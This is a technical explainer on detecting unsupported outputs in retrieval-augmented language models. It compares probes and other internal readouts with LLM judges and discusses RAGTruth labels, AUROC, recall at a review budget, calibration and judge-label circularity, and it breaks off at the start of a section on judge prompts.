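# Detecting unsupported AI outputs: reading a model's internal computations versus asking a second model to grade

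## What an unsupported output is and the two ways to detect one

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Many people and companies now use these models to answer questions from documents they supply, but the answers can include unsupported outputs, which are statements or whole answers that the supplied evidence does not back. Researchers mostly call these hallucinations, though that word also covers several related faults. Two common kinds of detector try to catch unsupported outputs. One asks a language model to grade the finished answer. The other computes a score from numbers taken from inside a model as it processes the answer.

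Suppose a town council runs a chat assistant, and a resident asks it when the Harlow Street library is open. The assistant works from this passage: "Harlow Street Library reopened in March after two years of building work. It is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Saturday." It answers: "The library is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Saturday. Membership is free for residents." The passage supports the opening hours but contains nothing about membership, so the sentence on membership is unsupported even if membership really is free.

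### Support, truth and contradiction

An output is grounded if the supplied evidence supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. An output can be either one without the other. The sentence about membership may be true but ungrounded. If the passage has a misprint and the library actually closes at 8 p.m., the answer "6 p.m." is grounded but false, and a detector of unsupported outputs should let it through.

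Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give the difference an exact form. Let R be the reference text, a the answer and c any one claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Each criterion returns 1 for an answer that fails and 0 otherwise:

- Support: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim c for which R ⊭ c.
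- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

If membership is free, the library answer gets y_faith = 1 and y_fact = 0. The formula for factual correctness still depends on the reference, R. It fails any answer that contradicts R, including a correct "8 p.m." checked against the misprinted passage.

The choice of criterion has large effects. One team member labelled 900 short answers for factual correctness, and seven language models then graded the same answers. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers and missed no errors. When the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17. Many of the 144 flags were probably correct judgements about support, and counted as wrong only because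 the labels recorded factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's results hardly changed between the two prompts (28 false alarms versus 24 on the same answers), so the effect also depends on the model.

An output can be unsupported because it adds something, as with the free membership, or because it contradicts the evidence, as "open until 8 p.m." would. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. An intrinsic hallucination need not contradict the source; they count "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the article mentions the candidacy but does not confirm that it is over. They also found that more than 90% of the extrinsic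 additions were false. That figure is a poor guide to how often a present-day model's additions are wrong, because it comes from the summarizers of 2020. Even among those, the models with the most prior training had the highest share of true additions.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset that much of the research on detection uses. It contains 17,790 answers by six models, with human labels on the exact words that lack support. Conflicts in it can be slight. One passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30. An answer that gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures was labelled an evident conflict. Additions were considerably more common than conflicts. Under the strict labelling rule for additions, a detail that the passage does not mention, such as a restaurant taking credit cards, counts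 as unsupported even if it may well be true. Niu and colleagues use this rule because models often get detailed facts wrong and operators usually instruct them not to add any. They also mark these possibly true spans separately, so that a user with a looser standard can drop them. By the strict rule, 43.1% of the answers had at least one unsupported span. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but on only 78.8% of spans, so even careful readers differ over exactly which words are unsupported.

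Papers define these terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or with the training data, which the RAGTruth rule leaves out. "Faithfulness" often means support by a source, but *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes another use, in which an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the model's internal reasoning.

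### Why the right passage is not enough

The library assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds passages relevant to the question in a collection of documents, the software places them in the prompt (the text that the model receives), and a language model, the generator, writes the answer. RAG lets an operator change the facts the model receives without retraining it, but the model keeps what it learned in training. Suppose the library closed at 8 p.m. before the building work, and many web pages in the training data give that hour. The generator then has 6 p.m. in its prompt but has learned to associate the library with 8 p.m. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict.

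Whether a model answers from memory or follows the prompt depends on both the model and the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often, though model families differed widely, and rewording the question alone could change how often a model relied on memory by 80 percentage points or more. Commercial models seem to follow the prompt more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, each preceded by one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and models followed false sentences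 about well-known facts less often than those about obscure ones.

These rates suggest that capable models seldom contradict a single short, assertive passage. They are weaker evidence about long prompts with several documents, and no evidence about additions like the one on membership, where the passage contains nothing that could conflict with the model's learned knowledge.

### The parts of the model that readouts use

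Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the value of that sum at that point.

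Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, when the generator is about to write the closing hour, a head can copy "6 p.m." from the passage and add it to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward block (or MLP) works on each token's vector separately, and researchers commonly treat it as the place where the model stores learned facts. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities.

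A forward pass is one run of a text through all of a model's layers. A model needs a forward pass for each new token it writes, but only one to read a finished answer. In the largest GPT-2, a single pass over a 200-token text produces 9,600 hidden states, or about 15 million numbers, and anyone designing an internal readout has to choose which of them to use.

Hidden states from the middle of the stack have no obvious meaning to a human reader. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, makes some of them legible by applying the model's last step early:

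LogitLens(x^ℓ) = LayerNorm(x^ℓ) W_U

Here x^ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax then gives the word prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. In the library case, the lens might show "6" ahead at layer 25 and "8" ahead at layer 40, which would suggest that later layers favored the learned hour over the one in the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues used the lens on their conflicting capitals and found that the memorized answer and the prompt's answer separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

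The lens shows only part of what a hidden state contains, by nostalgebraist's own account. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens also gives implausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a trained refinement.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation in *ReDeEP* for why a generator departs from a correct passage. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model. Certain attention heads copy material from the passage. In unsupported answers, the model tends to lose that material before it reaches the output, while feed-forward blocks in later layers add too much learned knowledge to the residual stream. To test whether these parts were causes, the researchers added noise to the copying heads and amplified those feed-forward blocks. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions on truthful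 answers more than the same changes elsewhere did. One model is limited evidence for a general explanation, but the explanation is specific enough for others to check.

### The two detectors on the library answer

A judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to grade whether the evidence supports an answer. It receives the passage, the question and the answer as text, with an instruction such as "Does the passage support every statement in the answer? Reply yes or no." A good judge replies "no" here, and on request it can point to the sentence on membership. A finer grade is available too. At the place where the verdict comes next, the judge has a next-token probability for "yes" and another for "no", and the verdict probability is the share that goes to "yes":

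p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses this quantity, summed over all the tokens that can express each verdict. Answers with p = 0.45 and p = 0.02 would both get a "no", but ranking by p would put the second well ahead in the queue for checking.

An internal readout scores a text using a model's internal computations instead of its stated verdict. Software runs the text through the model and collects hidden states, attention weights or layer-by-layer predictions. A formula then reduces these to one number, say 0.83 for the library answer, with no explanation. To turn the number into a decision, someone has to compare it with the scores of labeled answers and pick a threshold.

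### Whose states, and who gets asked

Three arrangements are easy to confuse, because all of them involve a language model processing the same answer.

To read the generator's own states, an operator either records them while the model writes or runs the finished text through the same weights again (the weights are the numbers set by training). Both methods require access to the weights, so neither works on a generator behind a closed service that only accepts and returns text. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) also point out in *Grounding Probes* that a classifier fitted to one generator's states becomes invalid when the operator switches to another generator.

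Software can avoid both problems by examining the hidden states of an observer model, a separate model that reads an answer it did not write. Rathmayr and colleagues present this idea as new, but *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) had already described it. The operator needs the observer's weights but only the generator's text, so the method works even when the generator is a closed service. Rathmayr and colleagues tie each fitted classifier to one observer, one layer and one numerical precision, so the classifier depends on the observer instead of the generator.

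Asking for a verdict requires the least access. Any model can act as judge, including the one that generated the output, and a yes-or-no verdict requires only sending and receiving text. Calculating the verdict's probability also requires the judge's output probabilities, which some services return for a limited number of top tokens and others don't return at all.

| Arrangement | What the detector takes | Access it needs | Works with a closed generator? |
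|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own states | Internal numbers from the model that wrote the answer | Generator's weights | No |
| Observer's states | Internal numbers from a separate model that reads the answer | Observer's weights, plus the text | Yes |
| Verdict | A stated grade | Text access to a judge | Yes |
| Verdict probability | Probability of "yes" against "no" | Output probabilities from a judge | Yes, if the judge's service returns them |

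A single model can serve as both observer and judge. Gulati and Wunder took a verdict probability and a set of attention-head outputs from the same model on the same prompt, though their task was to find wrong solutions to mathematics problems, not unsupported statements. Rathmayr and colleagues compared a classifier on each observer's hidden states with that observer's own probability of "yes". Both methods in such a comparison use the same model, so capability is equal and only the way of extracting the answer differs.

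However, an observer cannot fully replace the generator. Its states describe how the observer represents the answer and are at best indirect evidence of how the generator came to write it. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) faced this limitation in *SIRIN*, which presents a toolkit that supports generator states, a proxy model or text alone. On RAGTruth, where the generators' states were unavailable, they fitted classifiers to a proxy's states but reported no uncertainty scores, because a proxy's uncertainty matches the original generator's poorly.

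### What "mechanistic" covers

Many papers on internal readouts call their methods mechanistic, but they use the word for very different things. Elhage and colleagues use "mechanistic interpretability" for the attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. By that standard, a mechanistic score should measure some identified process. The scores of Sun and colleagues meet this standard because one measures how much the answer draws on the passage through the attention heads, and another measures how much the feed-forward blocks add.

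A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label, without any theory of what the model is doing. O'Neill and colleagues use a probe as their detector, a logistic regression on the hidden state at the final full stop, although they speak of mechanistic insights. They also traced which feed-forward blocks contribute to the signal and changed a generator's summaries by adding the probe's direction to its hidden states. This is evidence that the direction has some causal role, but the detection score still comes from a fitted classifier. Rathmayr and colleagues use the term "mechanism" more carefully, saying that *ReDeEP*, but not their own probe, goes "further into mechanism".

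The distinction matters most when a detector fails. A mechanistic score fails if it rests on a wrong account of the model's internal process, or if that process works differently in another model. A probe can fail because it learned to detect something that only happened to accompany unsupported answers in its training examples, such as their length.

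## Measuring and comparing detection accuracy

To compare two detectors, a researcher needs a set of answers that people have already checked and a rule for summarizing each detector's scores as a single number. Changing either the answers or the rule can change the result by more than the difference between the detectors.

### The test material

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from 2,965 inputs across three tasks. In question answering, a model answers an everyday question using three retrieved web passages. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar using a structured record and up to three customer reviews. In summarization, it condenses a news article. Six models from 2023 responded to every input: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama-2-chat (7B, 13B and 70B). Two annotators reviewed each response, with a third review if they differed considerably.

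The base rate, or share of answers that are unsupported, is 68.6% for data-to-text writing, 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for summaries. Models often mishandled the structured records used in data-to-text writing. For example, some treated an empty field as a "no", which the labelling rules count as unsupported.

Niu and colleagues set aside 150 inputs from each task for testing. Each input has six answers, which gives 2,700 test answers, of which 34.9% are unsupported. The other 15,090 answers are available for training.

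RAGTruth's labels contain mistakes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases in which a refined set of labels differs from the originals. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing. The largest group of newly marked spans (39%) is generalizations that go beyond the passage. A detector that flags one of these errors is scored as wrong under the original labels, so small differences between very accurate detectors on RAGTruth may be due more to labeling mistakes than to how well the detectors work.

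### Labels for answers and labels for sentences

Marked spans can be turned into labels of different sizes. A sentence gets the label 1 if it overlaps a marked span and 0 otherwise. An answer gets the label 1 if any of its sentences does:

y = max(y₁, …, yₘ)

In the library example, the sentence on opening hours gets 0 and the sentence on free membership gets 1, so the whole answer gets 1. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges that this rule ignores severity, so an answer with one small embellishment counts the same as one that is invented throughout.

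Sentence-level and answer-level results are not comparable, even on the same texts. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, sampled 300 supported and 300 unsupported answers from RAGTruth, but only 534 of their 4,191 sentences (13%) were unsupported. Answer-level results also depend on how a detector combines its sentence scores. Bouke's detector measures how much less likely a sentence becomes when the evidence is removed. Scoring each answer by its most suspicious sentence ranked answers better than averaging over all its sentences (an AUROC of 0.814 against 0.736), because one unsupported sentence is enough to make an answer unsupported, and averaging dilutes that sentence's score.

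Some datasets, such as HalluRAG, have labels only for whole sentences. HalluRAG's labels come from GPT-4o. *CORTEX* (2026) uses them to train a token-level detector by treating every token in a flagged sentence as unsupported, even those the evidence supports. Sentences are also hard for people to label accurately. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labeled sentences as "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary". After two rounds of training, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, so the benchmark uses a majority vote.

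### Keeping each source on one side of the split

A detector that learns from labelled examples has to be tested on different examples. Splitting the answers at random is not enough. RAGTruth has six answers to every input, and a random split would usually put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose five models describe the same restaurant and four of them wrongly mention free parking. A classifier trained on those answers could learn that "free parking" next to this restaurant's name indicates an unsupported claim. It would then flag the same error in a sixth description without having learned anything about whether the input supports the claim.

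The remedy is to put each source document and everything written from it in either the training set or the test set, never both. Niu and colleagues' split does this because they sampled whole inputs, and Bouke does the same with articles, meetings and sets of evidence. This matters most for probes and other trained detectors. A judge with a fixed prompt is not trained on examples from the dataset, although whoever wrote the prompt may have tuned it on some.

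### AUROC

The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unsupported answers that a detector flags against the share of supported answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

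Take seven answers. A detector gives the three unsupported ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four supported ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one unsupported and one supported answer:

- The 0.9 is higher than all four supported scores, which makes 4 correct pairs.
- The 0.7 is higher than every supported score except 0.8, which makes 3.
- The 0.4 also loses only to 0.8, which makes 3.

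The detector orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 10/12 = 0.833.

Now suppose the detector reports only whether a score is above 0.5. It labels the answers that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 "unsupported", which is wrong for the 0.8, and labels the rest "supported". Of the 12 pairs, 6 are still in the right order, because the unsupported answer is flagged and the supported one is not. One pair is in the wrong order (the 0.4 against the 0.8). In the other 5, both answers now have the same label, so these pairs are ties and count for half each. The AUROC is (6 + 2.5)/12 = 0.708.

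That figure is also the detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer. It flags 2 of 3 unsupported answers and passes 3 of 4 supported ones, and (0.667 + 0.75)/2 = 0.708. The match holds for any yes-or-no detector. Let t be the share of unsupported answers it flags and s the share of supported answers it passes. A random pair is in the right order with probability ts and tied with probability t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s. Adding half the ties to the correct pairs gives

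AUROC = ts + ½[t(1 − s) + (1 − t)s] = ½(t + s)

Applying a threshold to the scores does not always lower the AUROC. With a threshold of 0.35, this detector would flag all three unsupported answers and only one supported answer, for an AUROC of 0.875. But finding that threshold required knowing which answers were unsupported, and when a judge replies with one word, its threshold is already fixed.

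Scoring a judge by its one-word verdict instead of the probability behind it can make the judge look much less accurate. Gulati and Wunder asked open models whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and scored both the verdict and its probability. For Qwen2.5 7B on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, the verdict had an AUROC of 0.582 and the probability 0.873, though both came from the same prompt and forward pass. Comparing a probe's continuous score with the one-word verdict would therefore have overstated the probe's advantage by up to 0.29 AUROC. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) uses a fairer procedure. It restricts each judge to "True" or "False", takes the probability of "True" as the score, and uses validation data to set a threshold where a decision is needed.

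### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all of a detector's scores or dividing them by ten would not change its AUROC. A detector can therefore rank answers well even if its scores are useless as probabilities, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out.

AUROC also ignores the base rate, which is convenient for research but can mislead an operator. Suppose a detector flags 80% of unsupported answers and 10% of supported ones. Among 1,000 answers at RAGTruth's test rate of 34.9% unsupported, it would flag about 279 unsupported and 65 supported answers, so 81% of its flags would be correct. Only 9.3% of GPT-4's answers in the same test set are unsupported. Among 1,000 answers at that rate, the detector would flag about 74 unsupported and 91 supported answers, so fewer than half its flags would be correct, even though its AUROC would be the same.

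A second detector, run on the same seven answers, illustrates a further problem for an operator with few reviewers. Each row below lists the answers from most to least suspicious, with U for unsupported and S for supported.

| Detector | Ranking | AUROC | Unsupported answers found in the top 2 | Found in the top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | U S U U S S S | 0.833 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
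| B | U U S S U S S | 0.833 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

B is the better choice for someone with time to check two answers, and A is better for someone with time to check four, although the two are equal by AUROC.

Gulati and Wunder make this precise. Let π be the base rate, m the review budget (the fraction of answers that can be checked) and R(m) the recall at that budget, meaning the share of all unsupported answers that fall within the most suspicious fraction m. Their identity is

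∫₀¹ R(m) dm = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

They state the equation for wrong solutions to mathematics problems, but the proof works for any two classes. The left side is recall averaged over every budget, from checking no answers to checking all of them. On the right, π/2 is the same for all detectors because it comes from how unsupported answers rank against each other in the queue. The other term measures how they rank against supported answers.

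For a finite set of N answers, the identity needs a correction of 1/(2N). For example, Detector A's recall after checking one through seven answers is 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.762. The identity gives 3/14 + (4/7)(0.833) = 0.690, and adding the correction of 1/14 gives 0.762.

AUROC is thus a restatement of average recall in which checking 80% of outputs counts as much as checking 5%. Few operators can check 80% of what their assistant writes. If they can check only 5%, it makes more sense to compare detectors by their recall at 5%.

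### From recall to the errors that get through

Recall at a budget describes what reviewers catch. Users are exposed to what reviewers miss, and Gulati and Wunder's other identity gives that figure, the residual risk among answers that nobody checked:

residual risk = π × (1 − R) / (1 − m)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are unsupported and escaped review. The denominator is the share of answers that went unreviewed.

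In one of their experiments, 80 of 1,319 answers were errors (a base rate of 0.061), and reviewers could check 66 answers (a budget of 5%). The 66 answers ranked highest by a probe included 39 of the errors, a recall of 0.487. That left 41 errors among the other 1,253 answers, for a residual risk of 0.061 × 0.513/0.95, or about 3.3%. The judge's top 66 included 21 errors, a recall of 0.263, and left 59, for a residual risk of 0.061 × 0.737/0.95, or about 4.7%.

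Recall and residual risk can each be calculated from the other once the base rate and budget are known, so if a paper reports improvements in both, they are the same improvement measured in two ways. The same gain in recall removes more errors where errors are more common, so reductions in residual risk are not comparable between datasets with different base rates.

Recall at a small budget has a ceiling too. RAGTruth's test set has about 940 unsupported answers, but a reviewer who checks 5% of the set sees 135 answers, so even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 14%. Low recall at a small budget may therefore result from the budget alone.

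A fixed budget also requires a rule for ties. If 20 answers have the same score and only 8 places remain, the result could depend on the order in which the software stored them. Gulati and Wunder report the average over all ways of filling the places. One-word verdicts make the problem much worse because all flagged answers are tied. If a judge flags 15% of answers and reviewers can check only 5%, reviewers can't use the verdicts to choose among the flagged answers.

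### Average precision, F1 and calibration

Average precision gives more weight than AUROC to the top of the ranking. With answers ranked from most to least suspicious, each unsupported answer gets a precision value, which is the share of answers up to and including that position that are unsupported. Average precision is the mean of these values. Detector A ranks the unsupported answers 1st, 3rd and 4th, so its average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. Detector B ranks them 1st, 2nd and 5th, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. B therefore scores higher, which suits an operator with a small budget. Random guessing gives an average precision of roughly the base rate, not 0.5 as it does for AUROC, so average precision should not be compared across datasets with different base rates.

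F1 applies to yes-or-no decisions. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported, recall is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a threshold of 0.5, detector A has a precision and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is also 2/3. F1 depends on who sets the threshold and on what data. If researchers pick the threshold that works best on the test answers, operators can't count on getting the reported F1. Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this by keeping the threshold at 0.5. Their best probe has an F1 of 0.763 on the whole RAGTruth test set, but roughly 0.40 on the answers of the two OpenAI models, about a tenth of which are unsupported. The probe still ranks those answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82), and its F1 is low in large part because 0.5 is the wrong threshold for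 generators that seldom make errors.

A useless detector can also get a high F1 when most of the answers are unsupported. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find unsupported content and reported an F1 of 0.783 on data-to-text writing, with a precision of 64.3% and a recall of 100%. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, 64.3% of the data-to-text answers in the test set are unsupported, so flagging every answer would have produced the same figures.

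A detector is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are unsupported. The common summary is expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by score and averaging the gap between each group's average score and its actual share of unsupported answers, weighted by group size. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes have errors of 0.073 to 0.088 on the full test set and up to 0.121 on single tasks. Calibration matters if an operator wants to read scores as probabilities, and it helps when averaging the scores of two detectors. It makes no difference to someone who always checks the highest-scoring 5% of answers. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration figure for this reason, and because they rebalanced the training data, which shifts the scores.

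### How much of a difference is luck

The test set is a sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different numbers. Researchers usually estimate this variation with a bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the result on the new set, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

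A bootstrap comparison of two detectors should be paired, which means scoring both on the same redrawn set and computing the interval for the difference between their scores. A hard set usually lowers both scores, so taking the difference removes much of this shared variation. Two detectors can therefore differ clearly in a paired test even if their separate intervals overlap. Bouke redraws whole source documents instead of sentences, because sentences about the same document tend to succeed or fail together.

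When a test set has few unsupported answers, the interval around a detector's accuracy is wide. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers are unsupported, and the interval for Rathmayr and colleagues' most accurate detector on them runs from 0.807 to 0.930. Most differences between detectors in this field are smaller than the width of that interval.

The usual bootstrap keeps the trained detector fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different examples. It also does not account for picking the best of many attempts. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that they scored about 944 configurations on the RAGTruth test set. To measure the effect of one part of that selection, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on half the test answers and checked it on the other half. Selecting this way overstated the chosen combination's AUROC by only 0.002 and its F1 by 0.007. Few papers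 report such a check, and the overstatement could be larger with a smaller test set.

### Pooling different generators and tasks

Rathmayr and colleagues' most accurate detector averages the scores of a probe and a trained text classifier. Its AUROC is 0.924 when all six generators' answers are pooled, but 0.896 when it is calculated on the same answers for each generator separately and then averaged.

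The gap comes from pairs of answers by different generators. Mistral-7B's answers are unsupported 55.8% of the time and GPT-4's 9.3%, so many pairs in the pooled data compare an unsupported Mistral answer with a supported GPT-4 answer. A detector can get these pairs right just by rating anything that reads like Mistral as more likely to be unsupported.

Pooling groups of answers can raise a detector's AUROC even when it only distinguishes one group from another. Suppose one group of 100 answers is 80% unsupported and another group of 100 is 20% unsupported. A detector gives every answer in the first group a score of 0.8 and every answer in the second a score of 0.2. Within each group, all scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. When the groups are pooled, the AUROC is 0.8, because 80% of the unsupported answers have the high score and 80% of the supported ones have the low score.

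Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found something close to this in published results. They wrote a rule that calls an answer unsupported if the task is data-to-text writing and supported otherwise. On Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers, the rule's AUROC was 0.712. The mechanistic score of Sun and colleagues, which measures how the model used the passage and its learned knowledge, reached 0.732 on the same pool. Separating the tasks gave much lower figures:

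| Llama-2-7B's answers | Share unsupported | AUROC of the mechanistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing | 86.0% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 51.6% | 0.636 |
| Summarization | 46.0% | 0.577 |
| All three pooled | | 0.732 |

The pooled figure is higher than the figure for any single task, and the score did worse than guessing on data-to-text writing. An internal readout could easily detect which task the model is doing. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to tell from Llama-2-7B's hidden states whether the prompt contained a structured record, and it was right every time.

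Pooled results have some practical use. If a council's assistant both answers questions and writes summaries, and one task produces unsupported output more often, it is useful to review that task's output first. But the council could do that without a detector, by checking which task produced each output. Testing whether a detector recognizes missing support requires separate results for each task and generator, and Niu and colleagues separated theirs by task in the original RAGTruth paper. Many published figures for internal readouts come from a single generator's answers, so comparing them with a pooled figure unfairly favors the pooled one, which benefits from differences in base rates.

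### When a judge supplies the labels

RAGTruth's human labels cover answers from 2023. Researchers who want to study another generator, or to record a model's internal states as it writes, have to label new text. Using a language model for this is far cheaper than paying people.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, had this problem. They used internal readouts to detect citations whose source does not back the claim, in long reports written by two small Llama models. For labels they asked a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whether each cited document supported the sentence. Two people then checked 100 of its judgments. The measure of agreement was kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

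κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well, at a mean of 0.68. But this level of agreement still leaves many disagreements. For the 8B model's reports, kappa was 0.64, and the judge labelled 107 of 572 citations (19%) unsupported. If people flagged citations at the same rate, a kappa of 0.64 would mean disagreement on about 11% of all citations, more than half as many as the judge labelled unsupported. Dassen and colleagues also found that varying the judge's sampling temperature changed the labels by less than 1.5%, but a judge can make the same mistake at every temperature.

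Random label errors would pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 and, on average, leave the detectors in the same order, but a judge's errors tend to follow patterns. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B labels RAGTruth-style answers from newer generators, and its main error is flagging supported text, especially in question answering and data-to-text writing. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's labels with human ones on 1,853 answers to factual questions. The two agree on 95.3% of answers, but GPT-5 mini rejected 83 of 980 correct answers and accepted only 4 of 873 wrong ones.

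A judge's systematic errors make a comparison circular when the judge that supplies the labels is also one of the detectors being compared. If it uses a similar prompt for both tasks, it will score close to 1 whatever its real accuracy. Another model from the same family may share some of these errors and gain a smaller advantage. A probe trained on the judge's labels can also benefit, because it may learn to predict which outputs the judge labels as unsupported rather than which ones lack support in the evidence. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* therefore describes its accuracy figures as agreement with the labelling procedure and repeats its tests with labels from a second judge.

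Dassen and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem because they compared their readouts only with other scores computed from the generator itself. Human labels are much safer for comparing a probe with a judge, even though the available ones describe older generators. Where a judge's labels are unavoidable, people should check samples of both the answers it passed and the answers it flagged. GPT-5 mini's 95.3% agreement would be the same if all its errors had been missed falsehoods, and a detector trained on those labels would then fail in the opposite direction.

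## Using a second model as the grader

Building a judge involves choosing what text to give it, how much of the answer it grades at a time, what to ask in the prompt and how software turns the reply into a score. Each choice can change the detector's accuracy even if the model stays the same.

### What the judge receives and grades

A judge needs the question, the evidence and the answer. The question matters because a short answer such as "6 p.m." makes a claim only when combined with it. The evidence should be the same text that the generator had. If part of that text is missing, the judge will flag statements that the missing part supports. A judge given no evidence can only use what it learned in training, so it tests whether the answer is true instead of whether the evidence supports it.

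An operator can give the grader long evidence whole or in chunks. Bouke tested both approaches with MiniCheck and AlignScore, two models trained to check whether a text supports a claim. On sentences from RAGTruth, MiniCheck had an AUROC of 0.831 with the full evidence and 0.792 when it checked five chunks separately. AlignScore's AUROC was 0.791 and 0.765, respectively. Scores may have been lower with chunks because some sentences combine facts from two chunks, and neither chunk alone supports them.

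The judge can grade the whole answer at once or one claim at a time. Grading the whole answer takes less computation, but the judge can easily miss one small invented detail in a long, otherwise accurate answer. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) includes a prompt for the claim-by-claim method. The judge splits the answer into claims of at most 120 characters and labels each one supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, with up to two short quotations as evidence. The library answer would split into three claims: the hours, the days and the free membership. The judge should find quotations for the hours and the days but none for the membership.

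The finance prompt then combines the labels by dividing the number of supported claims by the total and converting the result into a mark from 1 to 5. The library answer has a support rate of 2/3 and gets a 3. An answer with 19 supported claims and one invented claim has a support rate of 0.95 and gets a 5, the top mark. This method is suitable for tracking a system's average quality, but it's a poor way to catch answers that contain unsupported claims.

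The alternative is to flag an answer if any claim fails, as in the RAGTruth labels, but false alarms then accumulate across claims. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 33% of fully supported answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

### What the prompt asks

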